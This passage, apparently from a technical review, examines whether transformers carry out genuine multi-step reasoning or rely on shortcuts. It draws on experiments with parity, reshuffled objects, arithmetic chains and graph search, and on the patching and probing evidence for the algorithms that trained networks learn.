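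Testing on longer problems is also common, but accuracy at a new length depends on limits such as the number of layers as well as on the method. How accuracy changes across many lengths may reveal more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula for how accuracy should fall with length if a model uses the same procedure throughout. When adding two numbers, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek matched the formula, but Gemini Pro made errors in an erratic pattern. All three matched it when the prompt made them follow one digit-by-digit procedure. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro normally switches between algorithms at different lengths, though this is a guess about what happens inside the model.

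### Hiding a rule from training

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a test that methods based on similarity to the training examples must fail. The network has to predict how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes over time. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells made up of itself and its two neighbours are 1. This rule, XOR, covers eight patterns of three cells, and Gray did not train the network directly on the output for one of them.

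Suppose the hidden pattern is 110, whose output is 0. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 010, 100 and 111, all give 1. Whatever the hidden pattern is, its closest neighbours have the opposite output. Gray proved that this makes nearest-neighbour methods, standard kernel methods and decision trees give the wrong answer.

The training data still contain an indirect clue. The network predicts four time steps in a row, and each prediction is the input for the next. If it gets the hidden pattern wrong at one step, it will make errors later at positions that do count in training. The hidden output can be determined from two time steps but not from one.

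Two-layer transformers recovered the hidden output in only 8 of 80 short runs. When Gray trained for longer on the six patterns that had never succeeded, 47 of 60 runs succeeded, meaning they reached at least 70% accuracy on the hidden pattern. These runs are strong evidence against a purely similarity-based account of what transformers can learn, but much weaker evidence of multi-step reasoning in a forward pass, because updating a cell once is a single step.

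A second experiment is closer to a chain of steps. The network receives five numbers, must work out which two operators link the first four, and writes out a calculation that applies the same operators with the fifth. Gray left each of 49 operator pairs out of training in turn and tested the networks on it. They solved 88–94% of problems with pairs they had seen, but an average of 41.8% with the missing pair. The best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%.

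A conventional program did far better than the network. It estimated what each operator does from the training chains, then tried every pair, and scored over 99% on the seven missing pairs for which Gray reports its results. The training data therefore contained the information the network needed. The network's partial success suggests that it had learned something reusable about the operators, along with habits tied to familiar pairs. The experiment also doesn't test implicit reasoning alone, because the network writes down an intermediate value before applying the second operator.

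### Predicting the errors

If researchers have correctly reconstructed a shortcut, they should be able to predict where the network will fail. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* with a small transformer that adds one to a binary number. They changed tokens and position information while the network generated its answer, and inferred its method from the effects.

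To turn 1011 into 1100, the network locates the 0 just before the final run of 1s. It copies everything before that 0, writes a 1 in its place and fills the rest with 0s. This skips the usual procedure of carrying a 1 from digit to digit. The method works as long as there is a 0 to replace, so it should fail on a number such as 111.

The network failed on every number of this kind. Of all its errors, 91% were answers with one 0 too few, such as 100 instead of 1000. The paper describes this as predicting 91% of failures, but the reconstructed method, taken literally, predicts which inputs will fail and not that a 0 will be missing. The researchers explained the missing 0 after seeing the outputs. The match is still much more specific than a drop in average accuracy would be.

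*Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) found a similar degree of regularity in networks that predict distant terms of the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and triples odd ones before adding 1. On 100,000 test numbers, one reconstructed pattern accounted for almost all the correct answers and about 90% of the errors.

The same check could strengthen the case for chaining. For "m=16-5, z=11-m, b=z+22", a chaining network should give the specific wrong answer 21. Lin and colleagues' tables report the share of wrong answers but not the answers themselves. If most of them equalled the chained total, general confusion would be an unlikely cause. If they were scattered over all 23 values, chaining would explain the failures poorly.

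### Why failing doesn't prove a shortcut

A network can fail because it learned no usable method. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 networks on invented facts about people and asked them questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" With 20,000 training questions, a network answered nearly all new two-step questions correctly. For four-step questions, accuracy was 2% with the same number of training questions, 6.3% with 50 times as many, and 100% with 100 times as many.

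The successful network looked up the people in the chain one after another. Patches that changed the first person had their strongest effect in the first layer, and patches that changed later people took effect in later layers. Networks trained on any of the smaller amounts of data failed almost completely, so testing only those networks could have led to the wrong conclusion that such networks can't do the steps. The amount of data needed also depended on the order of training. When the network practised two-step and three-step questions first, five times the basic amount was enough for four steps.

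Rare cases can cause more selective failures. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes an addition network that struggles with a specific rare case. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that early networks failed when a carry or borrow ran through many digits. Adding more such examples to the training data removed the failures.

The training signal matters as well. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes a two-layer network that failed completely at multiplication under standard training. It reached 99% accuracy after researchers also trained it to predict running sums, so the architecture was not the obstacle.

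A network may have learned an exact rule other than the intended one. In Gray's experiment, some of the failed runs had settled on a different, self-consistent rule, so their low scores on the hidden pattern didn't mean that they were relying on similarity.

### Why passing doesn't prove the steps

A correct answer counts only against methods that would have given a different one. The subtraction test excludes pure chaining, but a small correction makes chaining exact. For lines in order, the answer is

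$$\text{answer} = \sum_j (-1)^{k_j}\, n_j \pmod{23},$$

where $n_j$ is a number together with the sign in front of it, and $k_j$ is how many later lines subtract a variable. In the example with "z=11-m", one later line reverses the signs of 16 and −5, which gives −16+5+11+22 = 22. The rule never computes m or z, yet it gives the right answer to every chain, however many variables the chain subtracts. No selection of correctly answered chains can distinguish it from step-by-step calculation.

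In the network trained on ordered lines, the patching and attention-window results are evidence against such a rule because they show information moving from each step to the next. There is no comparable evidence for the larger network trained on 500,000 shuffled five-step templates. Its 92% accuracy with three subtracted variables rules out pure chaining, but the network could be calculating each variable in turn or working out all the signs at once.

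## Is a parallel solution a shortcut or a valid algorithm?

The sign rule for arithmetic chains answers every chain correctly without computing the value of any variable. It is a shortcut in Liu and colleagues' sense because it gets the exact result of a long process in few layers. They found that, in theory, such shortcuts are very common. The ones that ordinary training produced were nearly perfect on familiar data but unreliable on unfamiliar data, which makes them easy to mistake for statistical shortcuts.

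### Exact results in fewer layers than steps

Liu and colleagues state their results for semiautomata. A semiautomaton has a finite set of states, a finite set of inputs, and a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the state after $t$ inputs and $\sigma_t$ is the input at step $t$. The light with its "toggle" and "do nothing" instructions is a semiautomaton with two states. The network receives $T$ inputs and has to output the state after each one.

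A transformer with $T$ layers could apply the rule once per layer. A shortcut, as Liu and colleagues define it, produces exactly the same states with a depth $D(T)$ that grows more slowly than the sequence:

$$\frac{D(T)}{T} \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty.$$

The definition alone would allow a table that lists the answer to every possible sequence. For 100 instructions to the light, the table would need $2^{100}$ entries. Liu and colleagues exclude such solutions by considering only networks whose width grows at most polynomially with the sequence length.

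### Combining instructions before applying them

Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. The instructions are "swap the first two", "swap the last two", "swap the first two" and "move the last cup to the front". Following them one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally ACB.

A network can also combine the instructions in pairs, without knowing where any cup is. The first pair amounts to "move the first cup to the end", and the second pair amounts to "reverse the order". Applied to ABC, these give BCA and then ACB, as before. The method works because the grouping of the instructions doesn't affect the result, as long as their order stays the same:

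$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3).$$

One layer can combine all the pairs at once, the next can combine pairs into fours, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 instructions, since $2^7 = 128$. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, each position stores a list of where every state would end up. In layer $\ell$, one head reads the position's own list, another reads the list $2^{\ell-1}$ positions earlier, and the MLP block merges the two. This works for every semiautomaton. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the version for the light, in which the first layer computes whether each pair of inputs contains an odd number of toggles, and later layers combine the pairs.

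### When a fixed number of layers is enough

Some processes need even less depth. One example is a dial with 12 marks and two instructions. "Advance" moves the pointer one mark in the current direction, and "reverse" changes the direction. To find the pointer's position, a network can first count the reversals before each "advance". An even count means a step forward, and an odd count means a step back. The network can then add up the steps modulo 12. This takes two rounds of counting, regardless of the number of instructions. The sign rule for arithmetic chains has the same structure, with later subtractions in place of earlier reversals.

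Liu and colleagues generalise this with a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965, which states that any semiautomaton can be broken down into simple parts, each taking its input from the parts before it. If the semiautomaton is "solvable", it needs only counters that wrap around, like the dial, and memory cells that hold the last value written to them. A single transformer layer can implement either kind of part. A head implements a counter by spreading its attention evenly, which adds up the inputs, and a memory cell by attending only to the most recent write. The total depth then depends on the number of states and not on the length of the sequence.

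Reshuffling four objects is solvable because the 24 possible orders break down into counters that wrap around at 2, 3, 2 and 2. With five objects, a first counter splits the 120 orders into two halves of 60, but no further counter can break down a half. $S_5$ is the group of all reshuffles of five objects, and $A_5$ is the half containing the even reshuffles, those made from an even number of swaps.

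Liu and colleagues show that a fixed-depth transformer of polynomial width could track five objects for inputs of every length only if two classes of circuits were equally powerful. One class has a fixed depth and gates that take majority votes, while the other has simpler gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

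### Training finds parallel solutions, but not reliably

To see whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. A network saw at most a few million of the more than $10^{30}$ possible sequences, so it couldn't memorise the answers. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs predicted over 99% of the states correctly on every task. The table shows the percentage of correct states for the best and median runs.

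| Task | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light (parity) | 100 / 80.9 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Moving along a line of nine places | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Reshuffles of four objects | 27.1 / 22.9 | 72.5 / 43.6 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
| Even reshuffles of five objects | 46.7 / 30.5 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 |
| All reshuffles of five objects | 19.7 / 16.5 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

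The gaps between the best and median runs show that training was unstable. For parity, the best run of a two-layer network got 99.8% of the states right, but half of the eight-layer runs got fewer than 85% right.

Networks needed more layers for permutations of four objects, a solvable task, than for the even permutations of five, a non-solvable one, so the results don't follow the theoretical divide between the two kinds of task. But the grouping method needs only seven layers for 100 inputs, so the experiment can't distinguish fixed depth from logarithmic depth. Liu and colleagues add that tasks with more states also give the network more informative training labels.

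Liu and colleagues inspected only a few of the trained networks. The clearest case is the line of nine places. A step into the wall at either end has no effect, so adding up all the steps gives the wrong place. Their hand-built solution finds the last time the walker was at a wall and adds up only the steps since then. In a trained four-layer network, a head in the first layer attended evenly to all earlier steps, as adding them up requires. Heads in the last layer picked out the moments at a wall and did not attend to anything before them. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks implement their constructions exactly, and attention patterns alone couldn't establish that.

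### How an exact counter fails

If 1 stands for "toggle" and 0 for "do nothing", the light is on when the number of ones is odd. In the one-layer construction by Liu and colleagues, a head attends equally to all the inputs, so its output is proportional to the number of ones. The MLP block then computes this number modulo 2 by memorising whether each possible count is odd or even, using a few hidden units for each count.

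This solution is exactly correct if the MLP block has an entry for every count. But a trained network learns these entries from examples, and some counts are rare. Liu and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 40 inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. These sequences contain 20 ones on average, and only about 1 in 11,000 contains 32 or more. In a test where 80% of the inputs are ones, the average sequence contains 32.

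Accuracy fell sharply as the share of ones in the test moved away from 50%, and it was lower for counts that were less common in training. It was even lower for low counts than for high ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to associate low counts with early positions, where they mostly occur in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a stored state after each input, stayed perfectly accurate throughout, as did a transformer that wrote down each state and had a bias towards attending to recent tokens.

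*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence that transformers compute parity by counting ones. The paper introduces a system that compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights, and it compares two parity programs. One passes the running parity from each position to the next, and the other adds up the ones and takes the remainder. Transformers trained in the usual way behaved like the second program. They could handle some inputs longer than those in training, but not inputs with more ones, which a limit on length alone would not explain.

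Liu and colleagues conclude that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts". The partly learned counter does behave like a statistical shortcut, since it works on familiar data and fails when the distribution changes. But it fails for a different reason than the BERT networks that relied on the number of rules in a logic problem. The strength of that cue varies between datasets, so no amount of training could make it reliable. The counter uses a link that never changes, between the count of ones and the state of the light, and fails only because it is missing entries for unusual counts. Training on sequences with those counts could supply them.

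### Parallel solutions need not be brittle

Counting can also work at any length. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) describes a hand-built transformer that finds the number of ones, $k$, and then checks whether position $k$ is even or odd. The network gets the answer from the position number, so it doesn't need a stored answer for each count.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no single one-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths. Changing any one of $n$ inputs changes the parity, but for anything a one-layer transformer computes, the number of inputs that would change the answer grows on average only about as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. This limit doesn't apply to the one-layer counter of Liu and colleagues because they build a separate network for each length, with a wider MLP block for longer sequences.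 Kozachinskiy and colleagues also construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity at all lengths with ordinary attention.

Grouping the inputs in pairs should be more robust than a memorised table of counts. The network can combine two groups using only whether each contains an odd or even number of ones, which gives four cases. All four are common in ordinary training data, and a test sequence with many more ones still contains only these four. The trained counters are therefore brittle because of the particular quantity they compute, not because they compute it in parallel.

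Still, the solutions that transformers learn often seem tied to particular lengths. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured this with a sharing factor,

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}},$$

where $N_n$ is the number of training sequences needed to learn length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number needed to learn all lengths up to $L$ together. A value well above 1 means that practice at one length helps with others. On addition modulo 5, transformers scored about 1 or less in every training format. Recurrent networks scored far higher in the formats that suited them. Low sharing also went together with failure on sequences longer than those in training.

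A transformer can need far more data than an LSTM to learn the same task. In the most favourable of 15 training configurations, a transformer needed about 11,700 sequences of up to 30 inputs to learn to give the running parity at every position, while an LSTM needed two. Part of this difference is expected, because an LSTM applies the same weights at every step, while each layer of a standard transformer has its own. A transformer that groups inputs therefore has to learn to combine pairs, fours and eights separately.

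### Four ways to track a reshuffled row

Attention patterns and errors on rare counts are indirect evidence about what a network computes. Li and colleagues went further by comparing networks with the signatures of four candidate algorithms. For most of their networks, they trained Pythia-160M, a small pre-trained language model, to predict the order of three or five objects after each of 100 reshuffles.

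Three of the candidate algorithms were described earlier. The sequential algorithm applies one reshuffle per layer, the associative algorithm combines reshuffles in groups, and the parallel algorithm uses a fixed number of layers, which is possible for three objects. The parity-associative algorithm first computes whether the combined reshuffle is odd or even, which halves the number of possible orders, and then uses grouping to find which of the remaining orders is correct. Computing whether the reshuffle is odd or even is the same problem as the light, with each odd reshuffle acting as a toggle.

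For the patching test, Li and colleagues changed the first reshuffle in a sequence, restored the original activations in one layer from the start of the sequence up to some position, and checked whether the original answer came back. The further information about the first reshuffle has travelled, the more positions they have to restore. They also trained linear probes for the order and its parity. The table shows what each algorithm predicts for a sequence of $T$ reshuffles.

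| Algorithm | Positions to restore | Probe for the order after layer $\ell$ | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more with each layer | Correct at a share $\ell/T$ of positions | Improves with the order, or stays flat |
| Parallel | Only the first, up to a fixed layer; after that, all | Perfect from a fixed layer on | Perfect from a fixed layer on |
| Associative | Twice as many with each layer | Correct at a share $2^\ell/T$ of positions | Improves with the order, or stays flat |
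| Parity-associative | As for associative, but parity becomes fixed early | Improves exponentially | Perfect from an early, fixed layer on |

Some networks matched the associative signature and others the parity-associative one. Networks that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes ended up in different groups. None matched the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm, even with three objects.

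In the patching experiments on parity-associative networks, when the changed reshuffle also changed the parity of the final order, restoring activations in the middle layers brought back part of the original answer but left its parity wrong. This is expected if the last position has already computed the parity and is still collecting the rest. Some attention heads in these networks also focused on odd reshuffles. One did so significantly at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while the highest score listed for the associative networks was about 6%.

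The associative networks were generally more accurate on long sequences. In the parity-associative networks, parity stayed accurate at greater lengths than the full order did, so the weaker stage was the grouping stage that fills in the remaining information. Parity is an exact property of the order, not a correlation that could fail, although Li and colleagues call it a heuristic.

The researchers' warning that a matching signature is necessary but not sufficient also applies to their own results, and they expect the real mechanisms to be more complex. They knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm. A probe for the order alone shows the same exponential improvement in associative and parity-associative networks, so a researcher with only that probe and the three older candidates could have classified every network as associative. Researchers could be missing a fifth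 algorithm in the same way because nobody has thought of it yet.

### Steering a network towards one algorithm

GPT-2 networks learned the two algorithms about equally often, whether or not they had been pre-trained on text. Pythia networks tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pre-trained and the parity-associative one if not. A network's size made little difference to which algorithm it learned.

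Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a network learned by first training it on a different task. Networks first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even on pre-trained Pythia networks, which otherwise favoured the associative algorithm. Another task used artificial documents in which certain reshuffles tended to appear together, like words on the same topic. Networks trained from scratch to predict the next token in these documents always learned the associative algorithm afterwards. Documents made of random reshuffles had no such effect, so the extra training alone was not the cause.

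It is unclear why documents with topics should favour grouping. Starting training with short sequences had no clear effect, although Li and colleagues expected the parity heuristic to be less useful on them. Two of five networks became associative and three became parity-associative. For these comparisons, they classified networks by how accuracy changed with sequence length early in training and didn't repeat the full patching and probing analysis. The results are therefore better evidence about how the networks generalise than about their exact circuits.

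### Networks that get only part of the answer

A network can also learn to compute the parity of an order without learning the order itself. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from scratch and found that many tracked only which class the order belonged to, such as the even orders, and guessed almost evenly among the orders in that class.

If a class contains $f$ orders, such a network should be right $1/f$ of the time when it has the right class. The measured values closely match $1/f$ except at the first few positions, where the networks are often exactly right.

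| Task | Orders per class | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| Four objects, even reshuffles only | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Four objects | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| Five objects | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

On even reshuffles of four objects, one network identified the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact order only 24.98%. Longer training doesn't necessarily help. After five million updates on all reshuffles of four objects, another network still tracked little more than parity beyond the ninth position.

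Shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed these networks' predictions. Zhang and Li prove that, for sequences of three or more reshuffles, these classes are exactly what a network can always recover by counting how often each reshuffle occurs and ignoring their order. So the networks seem to have learned the part of the task that counting can solve. Their 25% accuracy comes from solving that part almost perfectly, although a score that low would normally suggest a poor heuristic.

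Recurrent networks can get stuck at different partial answers than transformers do. A recurrent network can follow one cup through a series of swaps by remembering only where that cup is now and updating its place after each swap. A method that processes the swaps in groups needs more, because its summary of a later group must cover every place the cup might be when that group begins. On even reshuffles of five objects, all six recurrent networks that Zhang and Li examined went through a stage of tracking the places of just two objects, which leaves three possible orders for the full set. When the researchers copied the relevant part of one network state into a run on another sequence, 90.0–99.9% of the next predictions followed the copied places. They found no such stage in standard transformers.

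### What genuine reasoning requires

By this report's working definition, a network that groups reshuffles can do genuine multi-step reasoning. The network must compute correct intermediate results and use them, but it doesn't have to go through the states one by one. In the cup example, the intermediate results are the combined instructions "move the first cup to the end" and "reverse the order", much like the "+6" that a network could get from "+2" and "+4". Li and colleagues' patching results suggest that trained networks use such intermediate results.

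A researcher who probes only for the state after each step could miss the associative algorithm, in which a position in the middle of a long sequence holds a combined reshuffle for several layers before it holds an order. If a probe failed to find the order in those layers, that would be evidence against step-by-step tracking, but not against reasoning.

The parity counter also qualifies on the counts it has learned, if it does count. The evidence that it counts comes mostly from its errors, so it is weaker than the evidence for grouping. On rare counts, the network may still compute the right number of ones but give the wrong answer. Claims about it should therefore specify the range of counts as well as the range of lengths. Claims about Zhang and Li's networks should also specify the quantity tracked, which is the class of an order, not the order itself.

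The number of reasoning steps a network performs can also differ from the length of the problem. A network could track the light through 100 instructions by applying them one at a time in 100 steps, by grouping them in seven rounds, or by counting once and taking a remainder. A network that counts may solve all 100-instruction problems, but this isn't evidence that it can carry out 100 dependent steps.

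## How many steps fit in one forward pass, and what happens beyond that?

A network that tracks a light by counting toggles needs only one round of counting, however long the sequence is. Finding a path in a graph is harder to shorten this way, because the next relevant edge depends on where the last one led. The number of layers therefore limits how far along a path a network can get in one forward pass. The limit depends on how the network combines information, and training on problems beyond it can change which method the network learns.

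### Adding, doubling and tripling

In a line of nodes, 0–1–2–3 and so on, each node has its own position in the network, which starts with a record of the node's immediate neighbours. The question is how far along the line node 0's record can reach after a given number of layers.

In the slowest scheme, each layer looks up the last node in the record and adds that node's next neighbour. A faster scheme adds that node's whole record instead. If every record reaches $r$ steps, the combined record reaches $2r$. The same doubling lets a network track reshuffled objects in logarithmic depth.

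Tripling works by matching records on their contents. At the start, the record at node 0 contains 0 and 1, and the record at node 2 contains 1, 2 and 3. Both contain 1, so a head at node 0 can attend to node 2 and copy the 3. In the next layer, the record at node 0 ends at 3 and the record at node 6 runs from 3 to 9. Both contain 3, so node 0 copies everything up to 9.

| Scheme | Reach after $L$ layers | 3 layers | 6 layers |
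|---|---|---|---|
| One step per layer | $1 + L$ | 4 | 7 |
| Doubling | $2^L$ | 8 | 64 |
| Tripling | $3^L$ | 27 | 729 |

The first row includes the neighbour that was in the record from the start, so three layers add three steps and six layers add six.

Trained networks usually fit fewer steps into one forward pass, partly because they need some layers for other work. Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer path-finding network used its first layer to read the edges, so it could climb only five steps.

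### Four facts in three layers

A causal mask lowers the limit further, because a position can copy only from earlier ones. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out the effect for chains of facts. Each problem lists facts such as 31→58 and 58→44 in some order, then gives a starting value. The network must output the value a fixed number of steps further along the chain.

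They assume that the first layer joins the two halves of each fact, and that a position can afterwards copy from any earlier position that holds a value in common with it. Under these rules, the largest number of steps $S$ that $L$ layers can take lies in the range

$$2^{L-1} - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1} - 1}{2}.$$

A three-layer network can take three steps whatever the order of the facts, and up to four if the order is favourable. With six layers, these numbers rise to 31 and 121. The bounds apply to networks that move information in this way, and might not hold for a network that uses another mechanism.

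With three layers, the network can follow four steps only if the facts appear in a suitable order. Call the facts a→b, b→c, c→d and d→e, with a as the starting value. In layer 2, the final position copies the first fact and so holds a and b. In the same layer, the position of c→d can copy from b→c and d→e if both come before it, so that it holds b, c, d and e. In layer 3, the final position matches on b and copies e, which is four steps from a. If b→c or d→e comes after c→d, the mask prevents c→d from copying it. No position then holds both b and e when layer 3 begins, so the final position can't copy e. Three steps work in any order, because whichever of b→c and c→d comes later can copy the other and hold b, c and d.

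Tian and colleagues then trained three-layer networks and tested them on facts that never appeared in training. The networks were right 99.6% of the time on three-step problems. Accuracy fell to 46.1% at four steps and 25.1% at five. On the four-step problems, accuracy was about 90% when the facts came in the favourable order and about 20% when they didn't. (The 35–40% mentioned earlier comes from the paper's appendix, which does not explain the difference.) A two-layer network, which should be able to do only one step, scored 100% at one step and 8.4% at two.

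The 8.4% is about what a network would get by picking one of the 12 other values in the problem at random, and the 20% is well above that. The three-layer network may be narrowing down the candidates when it can't reach the answer, for instance by excluding values it has already reached in fewer steps.

The researchers also took a problem the network had solved and removed attention links one at a time. The links whose removal changed the answer formed the predicted route. When they moved the third fact ahead of the others, the route broke up. This is direct evidence for the mechanism, though they show it for only one pair of problems.

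Merging steps also requires more room in the residual stream. Three-layer networks with vectors of 128 numbers got 11.9% of three-step problems right, compared with 72.2% for 256 numbers and 99.6% for 512. Four-layer networks can solve these problems without doing more than one step per layer, and they reached nearly perfect accuracy with 128 numbers.

### Searching from every vertex at once

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, studied graphs where, unlike in a chain, a step can lead away from the goal. The graphs are directed and acyclic, and the network has to name the next vertex on a path from a start vertex to a goal. The main network had six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask.

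They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a network has to search before it can choose. Lookahead can be less than the distance to the goal. If every wrong branch ends after two steps, the lookahead is 2 even when the goal is ten steps away, because the network can rule out the wrong branches without searching all the way to the goal.

The researchers compared three ways of generating graphs with up to 41 vertices. Random graphs mostly have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer. Star graphs are like the path-star graphs described earlier, but the number and length of their arms vary. For balanced graphs, the generator first samples the lookahead, with every value up to 20 equally likely. It then builds a path of that length to the goal, adds wrong branches that are at least as long, and attaches more vertices and edges so that the start and goal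 don't stand out by their number of connections.

Each network was trained on 883 million examples. The one trained on random graphs did badly even at a lookahead of 5, which occurs only rarely in its training data. The one trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs and less well on random ones. The one trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph. A test on random graphs alone would not have separated the random-graph network from the balanced-graph network very clearly, because few problems in such a test need a long search.

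Saparov and colleagues developed a method that reconstructs the successful network's computation for one input at a time. It starts with the last layer's attention links into the final position. For each link, the method sets the weight to zero, or raises it to the largest weight in its row, and checks whether the network's score for its preferred answer drops. If it does, the link counts as important. The method then marks links in earlier layers that affect either the answer or the important links in the last layer.

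The next stage determines why each important link exists. The method replaces one vertex name in the input with an unused one, or erases the information about one position, and checks whether the two ends of the link still match. This shows which parts of the input each end carries and uses. Finally, the method rebuilds the computation from the first layer up, keeping a link only if earlier links could have delivered the information it depends on and it leads to the output.

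The reconstructions fit an algorithm that the researchers call path merging. Each vertex's position stores a set of vertices that it can reach or that can reach it. In each layer, a position attends to a vertex at the edge of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own. If the set for vertex 1 contains 3, and the set for vertex 3 contains 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for vertex 1. This happens for all vertices at once, and the reach can double with every layer. The tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues also merged pieces of path, but only at spare positions and only to supplement its climb from the goal.

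An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried all of the path's vertices to the final position. In the trained networks, the algorithm explained almost all of the 2,000 inputs the researchers analysed. It did not appear in an untrained network, so the method doesn't simply find merges everywhere. The method shows that a complete route for the information exists and that the links in it matter. It doesn't rule out a heuristic running alongside the algorithm, as the researchers acknowledge, and they did not swap one vertex's set for another's to see whether the answer changed accordingly.

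The merges were often smaller than they could have been. For example, a position might copy a set with one vertex when a set with two was available. Doubling over six layers can more than cover a lookahead of 20, so training did not require the network to merge as much as possible. This probably explains why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer, even though six layers could support more steps.

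### Why larger graphs cause trouble

Depth was not the obstacle on larger graphs either. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero.

Making the network bigger did not help. On graphs with up to 31 vertices, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but the training needed to get beyond it showed no clear relation to size. The same difficulty appeared in networks with a causal mask and a more common way of encoding positions, and when the researchers wrote the edges as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

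They conclude that larger models will not learn to search robustly with standard training, but their experiments support this only for the small networks they tried. They also mention that much larger models, or training that moves from easy to hard problems, might succeed. The experiments do show that a network can have enough layers for a search and still fail to learn it.

### Training on problems that are too deep

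Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found a different way training can fail. They trained a two-layer transformer on a billion random undirected graphs of 20 nodes to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them. It got every pair right on almost all new random graphs, but on almost no graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. It failed in the same way on graphs made of two separate cliques, groups in which every node is linked to every other.

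The chains are short enough for two layers. Ye and colleagues prove that $L$ layers can handle every graph with a diameter (the largest distance between two connected nodes) of at most $3^L$. For two layers the limit is $3^2 = 9$, and the ends of a ten-node chain are nine steps apart. The proof uses a simplified transformer that has no MLP blocks and in which each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it.

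Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and wherever a node meets itself. The entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ in $A^k$ is positive exactly when a path of at most $k$ edges connects them. If the current records correspond to $A^r$, an attention layer can compare all records with each other and then copy the matching ones, which amounts to

$$A^r \cdot A^r \cdot A^r = A^{3r}.$$

This is the tripling scheme in matrix form. The paper also proves that the limit is exact for networks with no negative weights, since any such network makes an error on some graph with a diameter of $3^L + 1$. Trained networks came close to this limit even though their weights could be negative. Two- and three-layer networks were more than 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively, and unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit.

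The failure on two chains must therefore come from what the network learned. Ye and colleagues show that, if a network treats all node names alike, its weights split into two parts. One part passes information along edges and carries out the algorithm above. The other ignores the edges between particular nodes and works with totals. Its simplest effect is to give nodes $i$ and $j$ the score

$$(A J A)_{ij} = d_i\, d_j,$$

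where $J$ is a table of ones and $d_i$ is the number of links at node $i$, including its link to itself. Two nodes with many links thus count as connected. In a random graph this is often right, because well-linked nodes tend to belong to the same large component. In two separate cliques, every node has many links, and the heuristic connects all of them.

Training on graphs beyond the network's limit strengthens this heuristic. Suppose all nodes of a graph are connected, but some are more than $3^L$ steps apart. The algorithm gives those pairs a score of zero, although the right answer is "connected". The heuristic can raise their score, and it is never wrong on such a graph because every pair is connected. Graphs with several components weaken the heuristic, because it links nodes that have no path between them. If most training graphs are within the limit, the penalty for these errors can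 push the heuristic's weights to zero. The proof requires nonnegative weights and a large enough penalty from disconnected graphs, so it does not guarantee this outcome for every network.

The remedy is to leave out the graphs that are too deep for the network. When Ye and colleagues trained the standard two-layer transformer only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it solved the two-chain graphs and did better on the cliques. A small share of deeper graphs did no harm in their simplified network, but setting the maximum diameter too low did. A one-layer network, whose limit is 3, learned best from graphs with diameters up to exactly 3. With a maximum of 2, it solved short chains but not longer ones, and with a maximum of 4, it relied on the heuristic.

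This advice is consistent with the search experiments, where adding hard problems helped. The balanced graphs were hard but still solvable, because a lookahead of 20 is well within the reach of six layers when each layer can double the number of steps covered. In both studies, the network learned the algorithm from problems that needed many steps, but no more than it could take. Training on problems that need more steps than that can teach the network a heuristic instead, since a heuristic may be the only way to reduce its error on them.

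### Steps that resist merging

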